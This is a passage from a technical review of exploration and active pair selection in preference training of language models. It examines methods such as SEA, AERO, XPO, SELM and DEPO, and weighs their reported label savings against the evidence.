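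Comparing variants 1 and 2 gives the best evidence in the experiment that choosing pairs helps, because both language models learned only from the labeller's verdicts and the ensemble was used only to choose pairs. Comparing variants 4 and 5 also supports this, although there the chosen pairs could have helped by improving the language model or by improving the ensemble that picks the final answer. The results are shown as curves, with no label-efficiency figure for either comparison. The published label-efficiency range of 2 to 5 is for variant 3, which also uses made-up labels.

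Variant 7 keeps the language model fixed, as in the Gemini Nano experiment. Its win rate stopped rising once the ensemble had finished learning, because even a perfect reward model can only pick the best of the responses the fixed model writes.

### Labels made up by the ensemble

After its first 1,000 labels, SEA sends only about 70% of its pairs to the labeller. It labels the rest itself, using a randomly chosen head of its ensemble to predict the winner. These predicted labels train the language model but not the ensemble, which would otherwise be trained on its own predictions.

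They are meant to provide extra training examples at no labelling cost and to help exploration by teaching the language model to write responses that individual heads rate highly. Thompson sampling is supposed to find the best response under the head it draws, but it can do so only if that response is among the 20 candidates.

At this rate, the language model trains on ten pairs for every seven labels from the labeller, or 1.43 pairs per label. The labeller in the main experiments was noiseless, so a made-up label could not be more accurate than a real one. If made-up labels only replaced real ones, they would explain a saving of at most about 1.43 times. Dividing the published range by this factor leaves a saving of roughly 1.4 to 3.5 times to be explained by the choice of pairs. This estimate is rough because it ignores the possibility that made-up labels also improve the candidates.

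A variant with random pairs and made-up labels would have been a better test, but none of the seven has that combination. It might have done well, because in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, using a reward model to label new responses achieved most of the improvement of iterative training without further labels from the simulated labeller.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, developed SEA further by letting the ensemble decide which prompts need a real label. Every member votes for its favourite among 20 candidates, and the method computes the entropy of the votes:

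$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\hat p_j$ is the share of members that vote for candidate $j$. If every member has the same favourite, the entropy is zero. In the worked example, where two heads prefer A and one prefers B, it is 0.64. AERO then splits each batch of prompts at the point that best separates high entropies from low ones. Prompts with high entropy go to the labeller, with a pair chosen much as in SEA. For the rest, the ensemble labels the pair whose outcome it is most confident about.

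The method also discards pairs that the ensemble members predict to be close to even, roughly those where each response has at least a 29% chance of winning. This filter is meant to remove comparisons whose labels would be noisy no matter what the ensemble learned.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA and online DPO on general instructions, with up to 30,000 labels. They used Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), and ran each three times. AERO's advantage over SEA was small but consistent on Llama and clearer on Qwen. Its advantage over online DPO was larger on both, so SEA must also have been ahead of online DPO for most of training. This confirms SEA's advantage over online DPO in a different research group's experiments, with newer models and more varied prompts than Reddit summaries.

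The AERO result also makes it harder to attribute the negative result of Oh and colleagues to strong pretraining alone. They found no consistent gain in win rate with models of similar age, partly on prompts from the same source, UltraFeedback. But their active method used no made-up labels and measured uncertainty from the language model's own probabilities instead of an ensemble. Either difference could explain why SEA and AERO did better. The AERO experiment doesn't separate the two, because its passive arm had no made-up labels either.

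### Selection rules under two goals

According to bandit theory, live users and paid annotators should call for different selection rules. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 1-billion-parameter model and three rules: double Thompson sampling, SEA's own rule, and pure uncertainty, which picks the pair whose difference in reward varies most across the ensemble.

For the live-user goal, they measured the average win rate of the responses each rule sent to the labeller during training. For the annotator goal, they tested the latest language model on separate prompts at regular intervals.

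| Rule | Responses shown during training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| SEA's rule | Middle | Best |
| Pure uncertainty | Worst | Middle |

The ranking of the methods depends on the goal, as bandit theory predicted in the fourth prediction. Double Thompson sampling compares two likely winners, while SEA's rule picks one likely winner and chooses the other response to make the comparison informative.

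In SEA, double Thompson sampling produced the worst trained model, although it was the best rule in the Gemini Nano experiment. The two experiments used their labels differently, which may explain this. With Gemini Nano, the labels trained only a reward model, and the test depended on its accuracy among the top responses. In SEA, each labelled pair is also a training example for the language model. If two good summaries share most of their wording, DPO's changes to the winner and the loser largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that pairs of similar quality produce weaker updates.

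Their pure uncertainty rule uses the variance of the reward difference, whereas infomax uses the variance of the win probability. Suppose three heads put one response ahead of another by 3, 6 and 9. The variance of the reward difference is 6, but every head gives the first response at least a 95% chance of winning, so a label would add very little information. If the heads instead put the lead at −1, 0 and 1, the variance of the difference is only 0.67, but the win probabilities range from 27% to 73%. Pure uncertainty would choose the first pair and infomax the second. Infomax might therefore have done better than pure uncertainty did in the table.

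### Four arms with a nine-billion-parameter model

Asghari and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It sampled its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made them noisy. The same reward model also supplied the preference probabilities used to calculate the win rate.

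The experiment compared four arms, called offline, periodic (a form of iterative training), online and information-directed. The arms differ in more ways than their names describe.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labelled responses | Starting model | New model every 25,600 labels | Model updated every 64 labels | Model updated every 64 labels |
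| Pair sent to labeller | Random | Random | Random two of 16 | Infomax choice from 16 |
| Pairs that train the language model | Random | Random | Labelled pair and reward-model extremes | Labelled pair and reward-model extremes |
| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output head of reward model | Linear | Linear | Linear | Small networks, with ensemble |

The periodic arm starts again from the original weights each time, fitting a new reward model to all the labels so far and then training a new language model. Retraining more often should improve its results but would multiply the compute required, so the online arm instead makes small updates to its existing models.

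The two online arms also get far more training from each label. After the labeller judges a pair, the language model trains on that pair and on a second pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the same 16 responses. It then writes 16 responses to a different prompt and trains on two more pairs, the highest against the lowest and the second highest against the second lowest. The labeller therefore sees only one of every four pairs the language model trains on. The update uses the reward model's estimated probability even for the labelled pair, so labels affect the language model only through the reward model.

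Both online arms train on extra pairs scored by a reward model, which makes the comparison between them fairer. It also makes the passive arm much stronger than the one in the SEA experiment, online DPO, which has no separate reward model. Among the methods without a reward model that Asghari and colleagues tried, the best was only somewhat better than offline training.

The information-directed arm has one output head that trains the language model and an ensemble of 100 members used only to choose response pairs. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to the main head's reward. One network keeps its random initial weights and the other learns from the labels, so members still disagree where the labels haven't yet corrected their random starting points. These networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

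### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods, when Asghari and colleagues ran them, improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided the problem, but both gave a worse final model. Their solution was a small change to the update. For response $y$, compared with $y'$, the part of the update that depends on reward is

$$\left(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

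where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $y$ more likely, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the affirmative nudge. Each pair goes through the update in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the likely winner gets a push of +0.20 and the likely loser −0.20. With an invented nudge of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15.

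In standard reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to the weight on every sampled response leaves the average update unchanged, because raising each response in proportion to how often the model already gives it leaves the probabilities where they were. Here the constant does have an effect, because the model chooses each token from only the five most likely. Raising the probability of those five takes probability from all the other tokens, which the model never samples and so never gets feedback on.

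That may be how the nudge prevents collapse. This is an inference from the formula, and Asghari and colleagues report the effect without giving a cause. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem in offline training, where winning responses became less likely as probability moved to responses outside the dataset.

The penalty for drifting may also do less than usual to prevent collapse, because it pulls the language model towards a moving average of its own recent weights instead of towards the reference model. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move. The theorems about small β assume a fixed reference model, so they don't apply directly here.

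### How much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration

The information-directed arm needed fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for offline training. This saving comes from all the changes in the table of arms combined, including fresh responses, constant updates, extra training pairs and the nudge.

The effect of exploration is the gap between the online and information-directed arms. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves, with the information-directed arm higher, but don't give the exact size of the gap in either win rate or labels. The newsletter review in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also interprets the curves as showing that periodic and plain online training help but don't catch up with the information-directed arm.

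Exploration must account for less than the full tenfold reduction in labels, because the online arm also did much better than offline training. If the online arm needed 40,000 labels to match the information-directed arm at 20,000, exploration would account for a factor of 2 and the other changes for a factor of 5. If it needed 100,000, exploration would account for a factor of 5 and the other changes for a factor of 2.

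The two online arms differ in the reward model's output head as well as in how they choose pairs. Replacing the linear head with a small network didn't improve the other arms, so the head probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Tuning could matter more, because Asghari and colleagues developed each arm by trial and error. They don't describe repeated runs with different random seeds, and they chose to leave out some details needed to reproduce the result.

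Even if the gap between the two arms is real, good estimates of uncertainty might not be the cause. Besides the sentiment question, Asghari and colleagues describe a prompt asking why the US government ordered citizens to hand in their gold in 1933. Infomax picked two answers that give the same reason but support it differently, one with background on the gold standard and the other mainly with evidence from the article. The pair it ranked least informative differed by a few words.

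All these choices came from the ensemble before it was trained on any labels. At that stage its disagreement comes from random weights, so infomax in effect picks responses that the language model represents very differently. Later choices also reflect what the ensemble has learned from the labels. An arm that simply picked the two most dissimilar responses would show how much of the gain comes from variety, but none of the four arms does this.

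Infomax performed well here. It fell behind in the Gemini Nano experiment, apparently because it used labels to rank poor responses. A language model in training writes fewer poor responses as it improves, so infomax should waste fewer labels on them. The SEA results are consistent with this explanation, since pure uncertainty led to a better model than double Thompson sampling did. They also suggest that SEA's rule might have beaten infomax in the larger experiment, where infomax is the only active rule Asghari and colleagues report.

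In one sample win for the information-directed model over the offline model, a multiple-choice problem says that a person who walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have gone 20 km further, and asks for the actual distance. The offline model set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the options was correct. The information-directed model divided 20 km by the difference in speed to get five hours, and correctly answered 50 km. Any of the differences between the two arms could explain the better answer.

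### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with information-directed exploration would match one billion with offline training. They extrapolate from curves fitted to their win rates, $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each arm, but they don't report those values.

Write $a_0$ and $b_0$ for the offline curve, and let $m$ be the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate as $n$ information-directed labels. Setting the two win rates equal gives

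$$\left(\frac{m}{a_0}\right)^{-b_0} = \left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{n} = \frac{a_0}{a^{\,b/b_0}}\; n^{\,b/b_0-1}$$

The gain $m/n$ therefore grows as $n^{\,b/b_0-1}$. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies $n$ by 50. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 over that range, $50^{\,b/b_0-1}$ must equal 100, so $b/b_0 \approx 2.18$. Small changes in this ratio greatly change the projection.

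| Ratio $b/b_0$ | Gain at 20,000 labels | Projected gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 71 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 340 |
| 2.18 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3,500 |

Small changes in the measured win rates can change the ratio substantially. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that offline training reaches a 75% win rate at 200,000 labels and that $b_0$ is 0.05. Its win rate at 20,000 labels is then 71.9%. If the true figure at 20,000 were 71.5%, $b_0$ would be about 0.057, the ratio would fall from 2.18 to 1.9, and the projected gain would fall from 1,000 to 340. A fit to many points is less sensitive to such errors than this two-point calculation, but the win rates come from only 1,000 prompts and could easily be off by half a percentage point.

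The two arms also need very different amounts of extrapolation. There are 200,000 training prompts, so neither curve can be based on more than 200,000 labels. The information-directed curve must be extended to a million labels, at least five times as far as the data, and the offline curve to a billion, at least 5,000 times as far.

The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the invented example, the information-directed arm would reach 83.7% with a million labels. If it levelled off at 80% instead, offline training would match it with about 17 million labels, and the gain would be 17 instead of 1,000. Win rates are likely to level off somewhat, because an average near 100% would require the trained model to beat the starting model on almost every prompt, including those the starting model already answers well.

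Bandit theory allows a saving that grows with the number of labels, for instance when one method levels off because its labels never cover some of the good responses. Offline training may level off this way, since all its labels concern the starting model's responses, however many it collects. But a passive online arm avoids much of this limit too, so the projected growth could come largely from fresh responses. A projection of the gap between the online and information-directed arms would be better evidence about exploration, but Asghari and colleagues don't provide one.

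## Experiments that add an exploration bonus to the training loss

Infomax, double Thompson sampling and SEA all choose from responses that the language model has already written. An exploration bonus acts earlier, by changing what the model learns from past labels so that the responses it writes in the next round are less familiar. This only requires adding a term to the loss, without an ensemble or a candidate pool.

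### How XPO's bonus works

After $t$ labels, XPO trains the language model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\theta) = \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the response in pair $i$ that came from the reference model and $s_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is the bonus, and α sets its strength. Because training minimises the total, the bonus lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, whether they won or lost.

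The table shows the effect on one pair at the start of training, when the two models are still identical. It uses β = 0.1 and an invented α of 0.01. Each number shows how strongly the loss pushes a response's log-probability up or down.

| Loss | Push on winner | Push on loser |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| XPO, reference response lost | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| XPO, reference response won | +0.04 | −0.05 |

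With the bonus, the pushes on this pair no longer balance, so some probability moves to other responses. Averaged over many pairs, though, the bonus has no effect at first, because it pushes down each response in proportion to how often the reference model writes it, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The bonus pushes the model further from the reference model only after DPO has started to move it away.

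This can lead to exploration. Suppose the reference model writes a familiar response 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10% of the time, and no labeled comparison between them exists yet. Model A keeps those probabilities and model B reverses them. Both have the same DPO loss, but B's bonus term is about 0.018 lower per pair, so B has the lower total loss. B's implicit reward is 0.44 higher for the unfamiliar response, so choosing B means guessing that this response is better and then trying it often. If the guess is wrong, each comparison that the unfamiliar response loses adds 0.24 more to B's loss than to A's, which soon outweighs the bonus.

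XPO's guarantee depends on training finding B. But the bonus has an average gradient of zero at A, so a training run that starts there may explore less than the theorem assumes.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive the same kind of bonus from the principle of optimism. Labels reveal only differences in reward, so they fix the scale by setting the average reward of some familiar set of responses to zero. The best attainable value of the training objective, according to the model's implicit rewards, is then

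$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, the calibration distribution, supplies the familiar responses. Lowering their probability is therefore equivalent to believing that better responses exist elsewhere. In the example, with the reference model as $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, this value is 0 for model A and about 0.18 for model B.

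### SELM and VPO

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM at about the same time as XPO. SELM's bonus has the same form as XPO's, but SELM replaces the reference model after every round with the model it has just trained. The bonus therefore pushes the new model away from the previous round's model instead of the original one.

SELM also builds its pairs differently. For each prompt, the labeller ranks one new response together with two existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The best and worst of the three become the training pair, so some pairs contain no new response.

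Cen and colleagues' method, VPO, applies its bonus to the calibration distribution. XPO and SELM correspond to particular choices of that distribution. In offline training, no new labels will correct an optimistic estimate, so VPO reverses the sign of the bonus, which then pushes the model towards familiar responses.

| Method | Bonus lowers the probability of | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|
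| XPO, as defined | Reference model's responses | One from the current model, one from the reference model |
| XPO, as tested | Both responses in each pair | Two from the current model |
| SELM | Previous round's model's responses | Best and worst of one new and two existing |
| VPO | Calibration distribution's responses | Two from the current model |

The second row matters because Xie and colleagues warn that exploration can fail when β is small if both responses come from the current model. Their experiment took both from the current model, so it doesn't test the version their theorem covers.

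### Gains over the same procedure without a bonus

Setting α to zero turns XPO and SELM into iterative DPO, so a comparison with iterative DPO isolates the effect of the bonus.

Xie and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned only on example answers. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with two responses per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled each pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues split UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts across three rounds and used PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, as the labeller. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Zephyr-7B model that had first gone through one round of DPO.

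The table gives final scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Experiment | Starting model | Without bonus | With bonus | Gain from bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 8.0 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from iterative DPO. For example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues report a 16.2-point gain for Zephyr, but the same procedure without the bonus gains 14.2 points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain DPO did better after two rounds than after three, and SELM beat the two-round model by only 0.8 points.

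XPO also gained 2.3 points on Arena-Hard. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 73.5% before training, 72.9% after DPO and 76.0% after XPO. But Xie and colleagues compare single runs, and they caution that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. They omit the experiment from the version published at ICLR 2025, where they describe their focus as "purely theoretical".

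The bonus in that experiment was also very weak. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1. They set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. By the published formula, DPO's initial push on each response in the first round was 5,000 times as strong as the bonus. DPO's push weakens as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, but the two become equal only at a gap of about 9.2. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied α in SELM, a model trained with a value of 0.0001 behaved much like one trained with no bonus. XPO's α was at most a tenth of that, though the comparison is rough because the settings differ.

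Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that SELM beat iterative DPO on Zephyr even when DPO had twice as much data. DPO had already levelled off, scoring 22.1 after two rounds and 22.2 after three, so extra data could add little. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SELM needs only half as many labels.

Cen and colleagues tested VPO on simple bandit problems with 10 or 50 possible responses, averaging results over 50 runs. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly more regret than the version without a bonus for about the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run. These tests used β = 1 and β = 5, far above the values common in language model training. They also tested online VPO on summarisation and report that it performed better than their baselines.

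An independent test of XPO was less favourable. Liu and colleagues tested it in their summarisation experiments with SEA, updating the model continually instead of in three rounds. XPO did slightly better than passive online training with the 1-billion-parameter model and worse with the larger ones. A badly chosen α might explain the worse results, since the best value could change with model size and with how often the model updates. A stronger base model could shrink XPO's gain towards zero, but wouldn't explain why it did worse than passive training.

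### Bonuses that depend on past comparisons

XPO's bonus doesn't measure uncertainty. It treats a familiar response the same whether it has one label or a thousand. Count-based bonuses, which are standard in bandit problems, instead shrink as evidence accumulates. A typical bonus for an option tried $n$ times is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, so it halves after three tries and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 99.

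A language model almost never writes exactly the same long response twice, so counting exact repeats is of little use. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count similar comparisons instead. Their method, DEPO, uses a frozen language model's representations of the responses to compute a novelty score $b$ for each pair. This score is a multiple of the one Das and colleagues used to choose which pairs to label. If any two pairs were always either identical or completely unrelated, $b$ would reduce to the count-based formula.

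Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue that earlier bonuses depend on averages over the current model's responses, which past comparisons may cover poorly. After a few unfavourable labels, the model may stop writing a whole class of responses, including some very good ones. That class then receives few new labels, so the mistake can last for many rounds.

DEPO's practical loss may do little to fix this. Besides the DPO loss, training maximises

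$$\alpha\sum_{i}\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y'_i)+b_i\big)$$

where $y'_i$ is one of the two responses in an earlier pair. Since $b_i$ doesn't depend on the parameters of the model in training, it can affect learning only by changing the slope of σ, which determines how hard the bonus pushes on that pair. The default settings make $b_i$ about 0.02 for a typical pair. A shift of 0.02 changes the slope of σ by at most 2%, so the data-dependent part has no more effect on that pair than a 2% change in α. As printed, the formula also raises the probability of $y'_i$, whereas XPO's bonus lowers the probability of responses already sampled. That may be a misprint, but the 2% limit holds with either sign.

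The theoretical case is also weaker than it appears. Zhang, Tang and colleagues prove that the exploration part of regret is of order $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$ when the comparisons cover all $d$ directions of the representation by at least $\kappa$ on average. They contrast this with a worst-case bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$. But they also assume that the vector representing each pair has length at most 1, so $\kappa$ can't exceed $1/d$. The new bound is therefore at least as large as the worst-case bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

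Their main experiment starts from the same Llama 3 model as Xie and colleagues' and runs for three rounds, but it uses a different 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. It includes POPO, a 2025 method from Chen and colleagues whose bonus is the predicted probability of beating a comparison response. All four methods use the same labeller and sample responses in the same way. The last two columns of the table show win rates according to the training labeller.

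| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 92.8% |

XPO's gain of 2.1 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 is close to the original gain of 2.0 points. DEPO's gain of 5.4 points is the largest of any of these bonuses on that benchmark. In log-odds, the scale of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, DEPO gains about 0.2 both on AlpacaEval 2.0 and in the last column. Its gain in points is much smaller in the last column because win rates there are close to 100%, where each point is harder to gain. On prompts like those in training, its gain in log-odds is only about 0.08.

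Other results from the same experiments make these gains hard to trust. With α at a tenth of its default, DEPO should behave more like plain DPO, but it scored below both DPO and default DEPO. On prompts like those in training, its average reward was −3.89, compared with −2.36 for DPO and −1.94 for default DEPO. This unexplained drop from DPO's score is more than three times the gain attributed to the bonus.

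Two comparisons also report different average rewards on AlpacaEval prompts, 0.66 and 0.21, for what appears to be the same default configuration. That gap is much larger than the differences among XPO, POPO and DEPO, which are at most 0.06 on the same measure.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also offer direct evidence that DEPO collects more varied comparisons, but their figures are inconsistent. For DPO, they report that the ten main directions hold 69% of the variation and that the effective number of directions is 73% of the total. By their definitions, the first figure means that the effective number is at most $10/0.69^2$, or about 21, which is about 4% of the 512 directions they used rather than 73%.

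The DEPO paper includes a comparison relevant to XPO's design. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when both responses in each pair came from the current model, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model. Li and Yan's analysis of poor reference models predicts this kind of result.

The coding experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and preferred whichever program passed more tests. The scores are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

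| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO gained 4.9 points over DPO on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. The largest gain was on problems the starting model already solved more than half the time, whereas bandit theory suggests that exploration should help most where good responses are rare. The small gain on hard problems is less surprising, because if every program the model writes fails every test, the labels provide no useful information for a bonus to build on. Zhang, Tang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

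### Length, regularisation and tuning

Longer responses don't explain SELM's gains. After three rounds, SELM's average response was 1% shorter than DPO's on Zephyr and 1% longer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xie and colleagues don't report response lengths, but they use the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't report lengths for their chat experiments. Their labels for programs come only from running tests, so length can't affect those labels.

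The bonus might also help by changing the regularisation, which is harder to rule out. A bonus alters every update, so it could improve the trained model even if it never led to a more informative comparison. The first round offers a partial test because every method trains on responses from the same starting model, so an advantage from better data can't appear until the second round. The table gives each method's lead over iterative DPO in points. The first three rows use AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last uses the training labeller's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts.

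| Experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| DEPO, Llama 3 8B | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 |

XPO and SELM show delayed gains, as exploration should produce. The bonus's weight, α, was zero by XPO's third round, so any effect of the bonus in that round had to come from the earlier ones. But the differences are small, and changing the seed can shift a score by 3 points, so the pattern could be chance.

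DEPO was already ahead by 2.1 points before its bonus could have affected any data. In log-odds, this was more than half of its final lead. Unless the early lead was luck, much of DEPO's advantage on these prompts came from the altered loss itself.

SELM also shows signs of a regularising effect. After one round, the SELM model had higher implicit rewards than the DPO model for both preferred and rejected responses in held-out data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret this as optimism. However, Tang and colleagues observed that offline DPO training tends to make both responses in a pair less likely, and the higher rewards would also occur if SELM's bonus counteracted that tendency.

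It is also unclear whether raising or lowering the probability of sampled responses should help. Asghari and colleagues' affirmative nudge, which prevented collapse, raises it, whereas the bonus that Xie and colleagues tested lowers it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the nudge is combined with a restriction to the five most likely tokens, but they suggest that small changes of this kind can affect stability as well as exploration.

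Zhang, Yu and colleagues tuned most carefully. They searched over batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of rounds for the best iterative DPO settings, then used those settings for SELM. This favours the baseline, except that SELM has an additional parameter, α. They show its effect on AlpacaEval 2.0, where they also report the gain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues likewise show the effects of α and the scale of $b$ on the tasks used for their main results.

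Trying several bonus strengths α and keeping the best result can produce a gain by chance. Suppose four values of α have no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the four will beat the true average by about 1.5 points, which is close to the gains of XPO and SELM. Running plain DPO four times and keeping its best score would remove this advantage.

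None of these experiments includes a crossover comparison, which could separate the effect of exploration from that of regularisation. One model would train with the plain DPO loss on responses collected by a model trained with the bonus, and another would train with the bonus on responses collected by a model trained without it. If exploration causes the gain, the first model should show most of it.

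## Experiments that set uncertainty scores against random choice in DPO

A language model trained with DPO has an implicit reward $s_\theta$ that estimates the reward, so it can score candidate pairs without the ensemble that SEA and infomax need. Researchers have proposed several such scores that take little compute, but these scores select different pairs for labeling. In the broadest comparison with random choice, the best-known score brought no consistent gain.

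### Labelling the pairs with the largest margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use two scores. The first ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, which they estimate from $N = 8$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)$$

The second ranks pairs by the margin between their implicit rewards:

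$$m(x,y_1,y_2) = \big|s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

They label the pairs with the largest margins, because a model that is confident and wrong gets a large correction from DPO.

In each round, the current model wrote a pair of responses to each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs that scored highest. Training then restarted from the original model on all the labels collected so far. The random baseline followed the same procedure with 128 random pairs, so its data was also on-policy. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts. The table shows win rates averaged over nine seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit.

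| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

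Entropy alone did about as well as random choice on reviews, and adding it to the margin helped only on reviews, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin by itself. They don't report label efficiency, but their table allows a rough estimate. On reviews, random choice would need about 450 labels to match the margin rule at 256 (about 1.8 times as many) and about 700 to match it at 512 (about 1.4 times as many). On summaries, the margin rule with 256 labels matched random choice with 512, but that ratio is very uncertain because random choice gained only one point between 256 and 512 labels.

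All the rules tie on the first batch because the model is identical to the reference model before training, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero.

The stated reason for preferring large margins doesn't fully explain the later gains. DPO weights each update by the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome. For a pair with margin $m$, the weight is $\sigma(m)$ if the model ranked the pair wrongly and $\sigma(-m)$ if it ranked it correctly. If the model is right about such pairs a fraction $q$ of the time, the average weight is

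$$q\,\sigma(-m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(m)$$

With $q = 0.5$, the average weight is 0.5 for every margin. With $q = 0.7$ and a margin of 2, it is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Choosing pairs with large margins therefore increases the average weight only if the model is wrong about those pairs more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues show that their rule finds many pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, but it also finds pairs on which the model is confidently right.

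Another possible explanation is that near-identical responses have near-identical implicit rewards. A rule that favours large margins would then avoid these pairs, from which the model learns little, without measuring uncertainty.

The gain may also depend on model size. When Liu and colleagues reran the method in their SEA experiments, it helped the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model but hardly helped the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

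### Labelling the pairs with the smallest margin

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do the reverse. Their method, ADPO, sends a pair to the labeller only if its margin is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. For the other pairs, the model's own ranking serves as the label:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}\text{the labeller's choice} & \text{if } m \le \gamma\\ \text{the response with the higher } s_\theta & \text{if } m > \gamma\end{cases}$$

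ADPO is based on a bandit algorithm that is guaranteed to need only a limited number of labels, however many rounds it runs. The limit is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between the best response and any worse one. The bandit algorithm chooses pairs by a novelty score like the one Das and colleagues use, which shrinks as similar pairs get labels. ADPO uses a margin instead, which doesn't shrink in this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

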